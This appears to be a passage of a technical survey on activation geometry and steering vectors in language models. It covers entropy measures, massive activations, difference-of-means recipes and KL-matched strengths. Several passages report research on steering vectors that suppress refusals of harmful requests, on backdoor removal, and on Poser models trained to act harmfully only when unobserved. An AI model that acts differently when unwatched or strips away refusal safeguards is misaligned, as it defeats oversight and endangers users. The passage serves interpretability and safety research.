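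Standardising rescales each of the D coordinates separately, dividing it by its standard deviation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports participation ratios before and after this step. The ratio rose from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.5 to 89 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 43 to 94 in OLMo-3-7B. Before standardising, OLMo seemed to use almost thirty times as many directions as Llama, but afterwards the two were nearly level. A single coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama, but at most 1.4% in OLMo. A drawback of standardising is that the result depends on the coordinate axes, whereas the original eigenvalues stay the same if one rotates the activation space.

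The rows of Z can be the tokens of one prompt or the token averages of many prompts, with one row per prompt. Skean and colleagues call the result prompt entropy in the first case and dataset entropy in the second. Prompt entropy measures how varied the tokens of a text are at a given layer, and dataset entropy measures how varied the texts are. Prompt entropy usually grows with the length of the prompt because its maximum rises, from 3.4 nats for 30 tokens to 6.9 for 1,000. It also depends on the text. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, repeating tokens lowered prompt entropy in the middle layers, and inserting random tokens raised it mainly in the first few layers.

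If the first token of every prompt has nearly the same activation, with a very large norm, it adds a similar offset to each prompt's average over tokens, and centring removes most of that offset. But the offset shrinks as the prompt gets longer, because the average divides by the number of tokens. When prompt lengths vary, part of the offset remains after centring as a direction that mainly reflects length.

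Researchers who record one token per prompt have to say which token they used, because the participation ratio can depend heavily on its position. At the last token of the chat template, just before the model's answer, Reblitz-Richardson found participation ratios of 14.7 in OLMo, 8.6 in Qwen and about 10 in Llama. At tokens within the request, in the same texts and layers, the ratios ranged from 27 to 97. The choice of prompts can also change how layers rank by entropy. *Surfing the Activation Wave* found that the entropy of Qwen3-4B's first and last layers varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. Keeping only the 30% of tokens with the least certain next-token predictions reduced this variance by 36% to 48% without changing the overall profile across layers.

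A small sample lowers all these measures. If activations spread evenly over D dimensions, the participation ratio of N of them is about ND / (N + D). In 4,096 dimensions, this is about 98 for 100 activations, 800 for 1,000, and 2,900 for 10,000, although the true value is 4,096. Wang and colleagues collected 10 million vectors per type of activation and checked that the results were stable. With 240 texts per model, Reblitz-Richardson compared each result with a reference made by shuffling each coordinate separately across texts, which keeps each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. The ratios at the end of the template were only 4% to 8% of this reference, so the small sample doesn't explain why they were so low. Reblitz-Richardson also warns against estimating the uncertainty by resampling texts with replacement, because duplicate rows lower the rank.

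### Outliers in trained models

Real models contain tokens much like the one of length 100. A few tokens, usually including the first, have massive activations in a few coordinates, with values thousands of times larger than typical ones. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then persist with a stable direction. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance there, while it took hundreds in models whose activations grew gradually.

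Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B it held 97%, so the reciprocal of the largest share was 1.03. Yet Wang and colleagues found that the residual stream at the middle of the same model had an effective rank of about 90% of the full dimension, or roughly 3,700 directions. The outputs of attention blocks had an effective rank of only about 60% of the full dimension.

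Both results can be right, because Wang and colleagues left out activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean and used unsquared singular values. The formula alone can make a large difference. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the squared version gives 1.5 and the unsquared version about 2,760. Neither is a count of the directions the model needs, which Wang and colleagues checked separately by restoring directions one after another and measuring prediction loss. Recovering 99% of the performance lost without the activations took 96.9% of the directions in the residual stream, but only 39.1% in the attention outputs.

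Dropping the first token is a common remedy, but it doesn't work in every model. Delisle and Tan found that it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They instead remove the dominant direction and analyse the remainder. They tried this on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few learned directions, and found that a high score on total variance can hide large errors in the remainder. One set of autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

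### The dip in the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues tested whether the last layer gives the best summary of a text. They compared the layers of several types of model on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classification, clustering and judging the similarity of sentences. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that read from left to right; BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions; and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

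Prompt entropy dipped sharply in Pythia's middle layers, stayed high throughout BERT, and changed little across Mamba. The dip grew during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models. An image model that predicts one patch after another also had a dip, but four image transformers trained in other ways did not. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item from earlier ones, makes the middle layers filter out unneeded detail.

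Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the dip to massive activations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and a their alignment with the first, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same line. They prove that the largest eigenvalue is at least M + aR, so its share is at least

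(M + aR) / (M + R)

When M is much larger than R, this share is close to 1 and the entropy must be close to 0. In the example with 100 tokens, M is 10,000, R is 99 and a is 0, so the bound equals the exact share, 0.99. The other 99 tokens are as different from each other as before, so a dip in entropy alone is not evidence that the model has discarded information about them.

The theorem applies to any matrix with one very long row. To see whether it explains real models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 mathematics problems through six models. The entropy dropped in the layers where the first token's activation grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the two changes had an average correlation of −0.9. The same layers also had attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that receive much of the attention from many heads while contributing little to their output. Towards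 the end of the network the other tokens' activations grew, the imbalance shrank, and the entropy recovered. This account also fits the results of Skean and colleagues, who found the dip in the residual stream but only mild compression in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks before the model added them to the stream.

An ablation gives stronger evidence than the correlation. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the massive activation and the attention sinks disappeared, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper gives these values in bits, but captions for the same kind of plot call the quantity normalised entropy. For a 200-token prompt, an entropy of 0.5 bits means an effective rank of 1.4, while a normalised entropy of 0.5 means 14. In some models the massive activations build up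 in several stages, and the researchers had to block all of the stages to remove the entropy dip. They also mention cases where the sinks remained after the dip had gone.

It is less certain that the dip explains why middle layers do well on embedding tasks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear probes were most accurate at 25–75% of a model's depth, where entropy is low, while next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. They argue that compression makes a text's main features easier to read. But this part of their argument rests on low entropy and high probe accuracy occurring at the same depth, and many other things change with depth. High entropy can be useful too, so neither a high nor a low value marks a good layer in general. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, sometimes using the large model's activations. For Qwen3-4B,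 *Surfing the Activation Wave* found that choosing three layers for high joint entropy increased the number of accepted tokens by 1.6–2.2% over the usual choice, and that the lowest-entropy set did worst.

### Intrinsic dimension and curvature

Points on a circle have a participation ratio of 2, but the angle alone is enough to locate each one. Intrinsic dimension counts the coordinates needed to describe a set locally, so for the circle it is 1. Du and colleagues use the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, which divides the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the median ratio is 2 in one dimension and about 1.07 in ten, because the two distances tend to be almost equal in high dimensions. Du and colleagues discard the largest tenth of the ratios to limit the effect of outliers, and the estimator finds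 the dimension that best fits the rest.

Very short vectors can distort dimension estimates that rely on neighbours, just as very long ones distort eigenvalues. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) reports a median estimate of 52 for a set of token embeddings, with 22% of tokens above 300. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the median to 24 and left no token above 300. The short vectors had low estimates themselves but had raised the estimates for the other vectors.

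Curvature measures how sharply the activations turn from one token to the next. Skean and colleagues compute the differences between successive activations, then average the angles between successive differences. For the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the only angle is 90 degrees. For points evenly spaced along a line, every angle is 0. Curvature in Pythia's middle layers fell during training. Matrix-based entropy can't replace curvature, because shuffling the rows of Z generally changes the angles but leaves every eigenvalue the same. This limits its use as the single framework for compression, geometry and robustness that Skean and colleagues present.

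### What a change after steering means

The literature seems to lack a direct comparison of these measures before and after steering. The closest case is *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering* (2025), which compares the matrix-based entropy of the last token's activations under two kinds of prompt. Entropy was higher in almost every layer when the prompts included worked examples. But Cho and colleagues' code entropy fell as the number of worked examples grew, so neither result is a general fact about the entropy of activations.

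Much of steering's effect on the entropy can be calculated in advance at the layer where the vector is added. For example, if 100 activations have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, adding the same vector of length 1, orthogonal to all of them, lowers the exponential of the entropy from 100 to 19 without centring. A vector of length 10 lowers it to 1.1. With centring, it is 99 before and after steering, whatever the vector's length. A steering vector for politeness and a random vector of the same length would lower the uncentred value equally, provided that both are orthogonal to the activations. If only some tokens receive the vector, centring no longer cancels it, because the steered and unsteered tokens now differ along the vector's direction.

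In later layers the result can't be predicted from the vector alone, and a measured change there shows that steering has altered the geometry, but it doesn't identify which behaviour changed. Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 with two versions fine-tuned for embedding tasks, one with additional supervised training. Both versions produced more stable activations than Llama 3 when the text contained small errors such as swapped characters, yet one had higher prompt entropy than Llama 3 and the other had lower. A large change in geometry can also have little effect on predictions. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting massive activations to zero made some models much worse at predicting text but hardly affected others.

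A model's behaviour can also change while its entropy and effective rank stay the same. If an intervention rotated all the activations at some layer, every eigenvalue would stay the same, but the weights of later blocks would no longer match the directions of the activations. Removing one of 100 directions with equal eigenvalues lowers the effective rank only from 100 to 99, whatever the model used that direction for. These measures can help a researcher notice that steering has pushed activations into an unusual arrangement, especially when compared with the effect of steering with random vectors of the same length, but the researcher must examine the model's outputs to find out how its behaviour has changed.

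## Building a steering vector and checking its examples

Most steering vectors are the average difference in activations between the two texts in contrastive pairs, where one text shows the target behaviour and the other doesn't. These activations can also be used to partly predict whether a vector will fail before anyone steers with it.

### The difference-of-means recipe

1. Write contrastive pairs. For a vector meant to make a model agree with its users, both texts in a pair could contain the same opinion and question, followed by an agreeing answer in one text and a disagreeing answer in the other.
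2. Choose a token position. The last token is the usual choice, because only its activation can reflect the whole text. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and recorded the activation at the answer letter.
3. Run the model on each text and record the activation at that position, at one or more layers.
4. In each pair, subtract the activation without the behaviour from the activation with it.
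5. Average the differences.
6. Divide the result by its norm, if the vector should have length 1. Otherwise a strength of 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two averages.

Here are three pairs in two dimensions.

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2) | (1, 0) | (4, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 6) | (0, 2) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (3, 7) | (2, 1) | (1, 6) |

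The average difference is (3, 4), which has norm 5, so the normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8). Adding it to the activation (1, 1) with a strength of 2 gives (2.2, 2.6).

The vector (3, 4) is also the difference between the averages of the two middle columns, (4, 5) and (1, 1), so pairing the same six texts differently would give the same vector. Writing texts in pairs helps because it keeps the two groups similar in other ways. If the agreeing answers tend to be longer, part of the vector will represent length.

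Averaging over more pairs reduces only the unrelated variation that changes from pair to pair. Suppose each difference has a cosine of only 0.3 with the concept's direction, and the rest is unrelated variation. If that variation is independent from pair to pair, the average of 100 differences has a cosine of about 0.95 with the concept's direction. But any unrelated variation that all the pairs share, such as the extra length, stays in the average however many pairs there are.

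The examples also have to contain whatever triggers the behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A direction built from six generic questions worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger.

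The exact wording of the prompts seems to matter less. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared vectors built for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

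### Checks before any steering

Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean. In the example, the three cosines are 0.89, 0.99 and 0.89, which average 0.92. Unlike the vector, agreement depends on how the texts are paired. If the first text with the behaviour moved to pair 2, the second to pair 3 and the third to pair 1, the vector would still be (3, 4), but the agreement would drop to 0.83.

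Separation measures how little the two groups of activations overlap along the steering vector. The inner products with (0.6, 0.8) are 4.6, 7.2 and 7.4 for the texts with the behaviour and 0.6, 1.6 and 2.0 for those without it, so any cut-off between 2.0 and 4.6 separates the two groups. The discriminability index, which Braun uses, divides the distance between the two group averages by the typical standard deviation within a group. Here the index is 5 / 0.99, or about 5.

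The signal-to-noise ratio compares the same distance with the spread in all directions, including those that have nothing to do with the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, define it as

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

where v is the average difference before normalisation, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. In the example it is 25 / (5.33 + 1.33), or 3.75.

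These numbers are positive even when the pairs contain no signal. If 100 pairs of activations were pure noise, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the agreement would be about 0.1 and the signal-to-noise ratio about 0.01. The discriminability index would be about 9, which looks like excellent separation. It is so high because the vector is built from the same activations it separates, and with so many dimensions the averages of two random groups are always far apart. On new pairs the index would be close to zero, so researchers should measure separation on pairs that were not used to build the vector. For the other two checks, they can get a baseline by randomly swapping the two texts within each pair and repeating the calculation.

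### How well the checks predict success

Braun tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that steering worked well on some of these behaviours but not others. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher directional agreement and better separation.

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison to six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 were about personas, 5 about truthfulness and 7 about safety. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and compute the checks, and the other half to test the vector. At each steering strength, they subtracted the undesired answer's logit from the desired answer's and averaged the difference over the test questions. Their measure of success,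 steerability, is the slope of a line fitted to these averages against strength. For example, averages of −2, 0.5 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1 give a slope of 2.

The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with steerability across datasets and layers. Pearson correlation compares the values themselves, and Spearman correlation compares only their ranks. Manifold capacity is higher when fewer random dimensions are needed to separate the two groups of activations.

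| Measure | Pearson, lowest to highest of six models | Spearman, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor of steerability. It usually had the highest Pearson correlation with steerability, but directional agreement had a slightly higher Spearman correlation in all six models. For ranking candidate vectors, the two are practically tied. Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained. Correcting for differences between datasets reduced its Spearman correlation to 0.56, so it is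 less reliable for choosing between layers for one behaviour.

To find out why the checks work, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations by adding a known concept direction to a random selection of other directions. The signal-to-noise ratio and the agreement both correlated at about 0.9 with how closely the difference-of-means vector matched the true direction. Both measures were only weakly related to the number of other directions present. These results suggest that steering fails when the examples don't locate the concept's direction accurately.

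Braun's alternative explanation is that some behaviours don't correspond to any single direction, so no fixed vector can represent them well. Low agreement fits both explanations, but more and cleaner pairs would help if the examples are at fault and would do little if the behaviour isn't linear. The artificial activations can't be used to distinguish the two explanations, because they were built with a single true direction.

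All these correlations come from multiple-choice questions, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not measure fluency. A vector can shift the answer letters as intended and still make the model's writing worse.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can have a positive slope for a whole dataset and still fail on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of the same vector varied widely between inputs. For some inputs, the effect was close to zero or the opposite of the intended one, and steering hardly changed some behaviours. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with all seven prompt types. Each type had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs.

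Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to spurious biases. The answer letters could introduce such a bias. Suppose (A) is the agreeing answer in most of the pairs, so the vector represents partly agreement and partly the letter A. The agreement part raises the logit of the agreeing answer by 1 relative to the other answer, and the letter part raises A by 1.5 relative to B. Questions where A is the agreeing answer then move by 2.5 in the intended direction, while questions where B is the agreeing answer move by 0.5 in the wrong direction. With equal numbers of both, the average effect is 1 in the intended direction, which doesn't reveal that half the questions moved the wrong way.

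Measuring how closely the pairs' differences agree in direction wouldn't reveal this problem, because a bias shared by most pairs makes those differences more alike. Reporting the share of test inputs that moved the wrong way for each letter would expose the bias, and balancing the letters in the training pairs removes it.

### Other sources of vectors

Contrastive pairs are not always available. Someone testing whether a model misbehaves in rare situations may have no example of the misbehaviour. Alternative methods differ in the inputs they require and the objectives they optimise.

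| Source | What it needs | What the procedure optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Contrastive pairs | Nothing |
| Gradient descent | At least one prompt and a target text | The probability of the target text |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large amount of text | Accurate reconstruction from few directions |
| MLP neuron | The model's weights and a way to choose a neuron | Nothing beyond the model's own training |
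| MELBO, an unsupervised method | A prompt, and someone to inspect the results | The size of the change in later layers |

Gradient descent starts from an arbitrary vector and repeatedly adjusts it to make the steered model more likely to write the target text, or less likely if the aim is to suppress it. Subramani and colleagues found their sentence vectors this way.

A sparse autoencoder stores each direction it has learned as a column of its decoder matrix, and a researcher can add that column to the residual stream. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda report that one such column for anger in GPT-2 XL improved on an existing anger steering vector, but their results for a weddings vector were mixed. An autoencoder may not have learned the direction a researcher needs. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example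 generalize?* cites one experiment in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learned different features, and another in which autoencoders trained on ordinary web text missed a chat model's refusal direction.

Neurons can provide steering vectors without extra training. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats neurons as steering vectors that the model switches on depending on context. In this work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and what their vectors contribute to the output. Steering with these vectors worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

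Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), shows why a neuron's output matters when choosing one. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automated description doesn't mention the name. The neuron's relevant activations are negative, so it promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its stored vector. Adding the stored vector with a positive strength would therefore push the model away from the name.

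MELBO trains vectors to change later activations as much as possible, without target text. It can find behaviours nobody thought to look for, but it may miss the one a researcher wants. In one search for vectors that stop a model from refusing requests, only two of 32 worked.

### Are trained vectors better, or only less natural?

Steering vectors trained by gradient descent have worked well where good contrastive pairs were hard to get. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* used a model from Poser, a collection that includes models trained to choose harmful actions only when a scenario implies that nobody is watching. One vector, trained on a single prompt where the model behaved well, turned 93.4% of the model's harmless choices into harmful ones. Subtracting the vector turned 83.4% of the harmful choices into harmless ones. Poser's creators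 had built a contrastive vector only from prompts with good behaviour, but their models chose the harmful action whether the vector was added or subtracted.

The results, however, depended heavily on the training example. Of 24 vectors trained to stop Gemma-2-2B-it from refusing harmful requests, the best succeeded on 96.9% of the test requests, but only three exceeded 70%. Choosing the best of 24 by test score also overstates how well the method works. The 93.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer figure because the researchers trained one vector and adjusted it on a handful of separate validation prompts before the test.

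A comment under *one shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment too* objects that trained vectors push activations to places that ordinary text never reaches, but it gives no measurement. The claim is plausible because a single target text puts few constraints on a vector with thousands of numbers. Very different vectors can all produce the target on the training prompt, and gradient descent is not particularly likely to find one that the model itself uses. The large differences among the 24 vectors fit this explanation. But adding a difference-of-means vector can also take activations outside the normal range, especially at high strengths.

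The steered text gives some evidence about whether trained vectors are less natural than contrastive ones. If someone starts Gemma-2-2B-it's answer with a falsehood, such as that Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to break off with "Just kidding!" and correct itself. Steering removed such phrases. The researchers then measured how probable the steered answers were under the base model, the version before instruction tuning. Answers from trained vectors at two layers were more probable than those from a contrastive vector. This counts against the idea that trained vectors always produce stranger text, but ordinary text can come from unusual activations. I expect the label "less natural" to remain a guess until someone compares the two kinds of vector at strengths that have the same effect on behaviour and measures how far each moves the activations from normal ones.

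### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

A widely read experiment from November 2026 turned out to be difference-of-means steering in another form. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without gradient-based training. In its thinking mode, where it writes out long reasoning before answering, Qwen often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can natively read and write neural network weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that Astra wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches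 of practice problems.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of the same reasoning. It recorded every token's activation at one layer, subtracted the productive average from the looping average, and normalised the result to get a loop direction u. Then it edited the output vectors of 64 neurons in each of two layers. For a neuron with output vector w, the edit was

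w' = w − 6(w·u)u

This reverses the neuron's component along u and makes it five times as large. With u = (0, 1), an output vector of (3, 0.2) becomes (3, −1). If the neuron's activation is 2, it used to add 0.4 along u and now adds −2, so the edit has added −2.4u to the residual stream. Summing over the edited neurons gives

h' = h + c·u

which is the basic steering equation, except that c depends on how active those neurons are at each token. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, accordingly describe the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering. They improved on it by training a second vector to set the strength. The direction mattered too. On practice problems, removing the component along u from all the neurons in both layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while an edit along a random direction reached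 only 12.5%.

Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real outputs. A likely reason is that each synthetic pair kept the reasoning the same and varied only the looping. In real outputs, loops appear after thousands of tokens, and more often on problems the model can't solve. A difference of means from real outputs can therefore mix looping with position and difficulty.

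Astra's direction had only a small advantage in Barry's experiments. Barry labelled tokens in Qwen's own outputs as looping or productive with a simple repetition detector, built a direction from them, and used linear programming to choose which neurons to change and by how much. This scored 47.8% on MATH-500, while the same method with Astra's direction scored 51.7%, a difference of about 20 problems. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the direction from real outputs scored slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.7%. Barry's method fitted the size of each change to looping and productive tokens from real outputs, which may have made up for a less accurate direction.

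Gradient descent led to another form of steering. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only the weights with the largest gradients, and the changes concentrated on weights that multiply a nearly constant number. If that number is always about 5, increasing its weight by 0.1 always adds about 0.5, so the edit acts like a fixed vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to such weights. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, Syed's full-strength edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%, but with a limit of 32,768, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's about 45.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's gave 62.2%, so the two edits don't simply duplicate each other.

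None of this taught Qwen much mathematics. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scores 44–52% with thinking mode off, the default setting. Astra's edits to Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, raised its mathematics score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

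## Setting the layer, the strength and its unit

Using a steering vector v requires choosing a layer and a strength c. The added vector cv has length c‖v‖, so c means little without the norm of v. With c = 4, a vector of norm 5 adds a vector of length 20, but only length 4 if v is first normalised to length 1. The effect also depends on the activation, because the same added vector changes the direction of a longer activation less. Activation norms differ between models and usually grow with depth, so a coefficient copied from another layer or model can be several times too strong or too weak.

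### How a push changes angle and norm

Adding a perpendicular steering vector of length 20 to an activation of norm 100, written as (100, 0), gives (100, 20), which has norm 102 and points 11.3 degrees away from the original. Normalisation removes the 2% growth in norm but keeps the change in direction, so the next block receives an input with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original activation and 0.20 to the steering vector.

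Adding a parallel vector of length 20 instead gives (120, 0), with norm 120 and an angle of 0. Normalisation removes the extra length, so the next block receives the same input as it would without steering. The added vector still has an effect because the residual stream itself stays longer. If the block then adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, the unsteered activation turns by 5.7 degrees but the steered one by only 4.8. Adding a parallel vector therefore reduces the effect of everything that later blocks add.

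Most steering vectors change both the norm and the direction of the activation they are added to. If the activation has a norm of 100, adding a vector of norm 20 at 60 degrees to it raises the norm to 111 and turns the activation by 9 degrees.

### Four units of strength

| Unit | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute length | The distance each activation moves | The angle, if norms differ |
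| Fraction of the typical norm | The length relative to that layer's activations | The angle, if the push isn't perpendicular |
| Angle of rotation | How far each activation turns | How much the turn changes predictions |
| KL divergence on neutral text | The average change in predictions on that text | The change on other text |

Absolute length is adequate for comparing steering vectors at one layer of one model. A fraction of the typical activation norm transfers better to other layers and models, but the first token can have a very large norm that distorts the mean. If one token in 50 has norm 5,000 and the others have norm 100, the mean is 198, so a steering vector scaled to 20% of it has length of about 40, instead of the 20 that the median would give.

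Angles make it possible to compare methods with different controls. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares several rotation methods by varying a common angle from 0 to 180 degrees, and varies the coefficient of ordinary addition from −10 to 10. But the first three units all describe the activation rather than the output, and rotations by the same angle in different directions can affect the output very differently.

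### Why equal lengths can be unequal doses

The KL divergence measures a push by its effect on the model's predictions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, an audit procedure for steering vectors, use an approximation for small pushes that shows how this effect depends on direction. Suppose a push changes the logit of token i by δᵢ, and pᵢ is that token's probability before steering. The softmax multiplies each probability by e^δᵢ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the KL divergence from the original to the steered prediction is exactly

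KL = log(Σ pᵢ e^δᵢ) − Σ pᵢ δᵢ

When the changes are small, the first term is about equal to the average of δ plus half its variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term cancels the average, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ Var(δ)

Now let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The push cv changes the logits by about cJv, and substituting this gives

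KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv, where F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. F is the Fisher information matrix, and vᵀFv measures how sensitive the prediction is to a change in the activation along v. When the vector is added to the final activation, the input to the unembedding, J is the unembedding matrix. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out this case. At a middle layer, J also includes the effect of every later layer, as *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows. For a set of neutral prompts, one averages F over the prompts.

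Three vectors of equal length can have different effects on a model's prediction. Suppose the first raises the logit of a token with probability 0.5 by 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.01 and a KL divergence of 0.005. The second raises the logit of a token with probability 0.001 by the same amount, which gives a KL divergence of 0.00002, 250 times smaller. The third raises every logit by 0.2, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

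Sensitivity also varies widely between directions in real models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used F to choose the direction that changes a verb's form with the least disturbance to other predictions. For the same change in the verb, their method reduced the KL divergence among unrelated tokens in GPT-2 Small by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 compared with five existing methods. The factors were 1.8 to 3.6 in the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models.

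The approximation fails for large pushes and can be too high or too low. When the logit of the token with probability 0.5 rises by 4, the estimate is 2 but the true value is 1.3. When the rare token's logit rises by 10, the estimate is 0.05 but the true value is 3.1, because the rare token has become the most likely one. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) derives an upper bound on the KL divergence of a quarter of the squared length of the logit change, with extra terms for curvature when the logits don't change in proportion to c. This bound can be very loose. For the rare token with a logit change of 0.2, it is 0.01, about 500 times the true value.

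### Searching for a strength that meets a KL budget

To give two vectors the same dose, a researcher can choose a target, such as an average KL divergence of 0.1 on neutral prompts, and search for the c that reaches it for each vector. The divergence grows roughly with the square of c, so one measurement gives a good second guess. If c = 2 gives 0.025, the next value to try is 2 × √(0.1/0.025), or 4. If the divergence at 4 is too high, the right value lies between 2 and 4, and the researcher can keep narrowing that interval until the divergence is close enough to the target.

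Luo and colleagues searched in this way for every vector, including the random ones in their controls, and accepted KL divergences between 0.09 and 0.11. They measured the divergence over 16 tokens and used only prompts unrelated to the target behaviour, so behaviour scores could not influence the choice of strength. For two vectors of norm 1 with vᵀFv equal to 0.02 and 0.0002, the approximation gives strengths of 3.2 and 32 for a budget of 0.1. At equal strength, the first vector would produce a hundred times the KL divergence of the second.

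A matched budget doesn't make the effect on behaviour predictable at other strengths. In twelve fits, Luo and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew with the square of c, but the behavioural effect per unit of its square root varied with strength, so the effect wasn't proportional to c. One possible reason is plateaus, where small changes to an activation hardly alter later layers. The budget also depends on the neutral prompts and the number of tokens, so reports should state both.

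*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) applies a KL limit to the text the model is writing. From a fixed list of strengths, it chooses the largest that keeps the divergence of the next-token prediction under a threshold. This prevents extreme changes at any single token but also limits the intended effect, since a model can't change its behaviour without changing its predictions.

### Angle and norm across seven models

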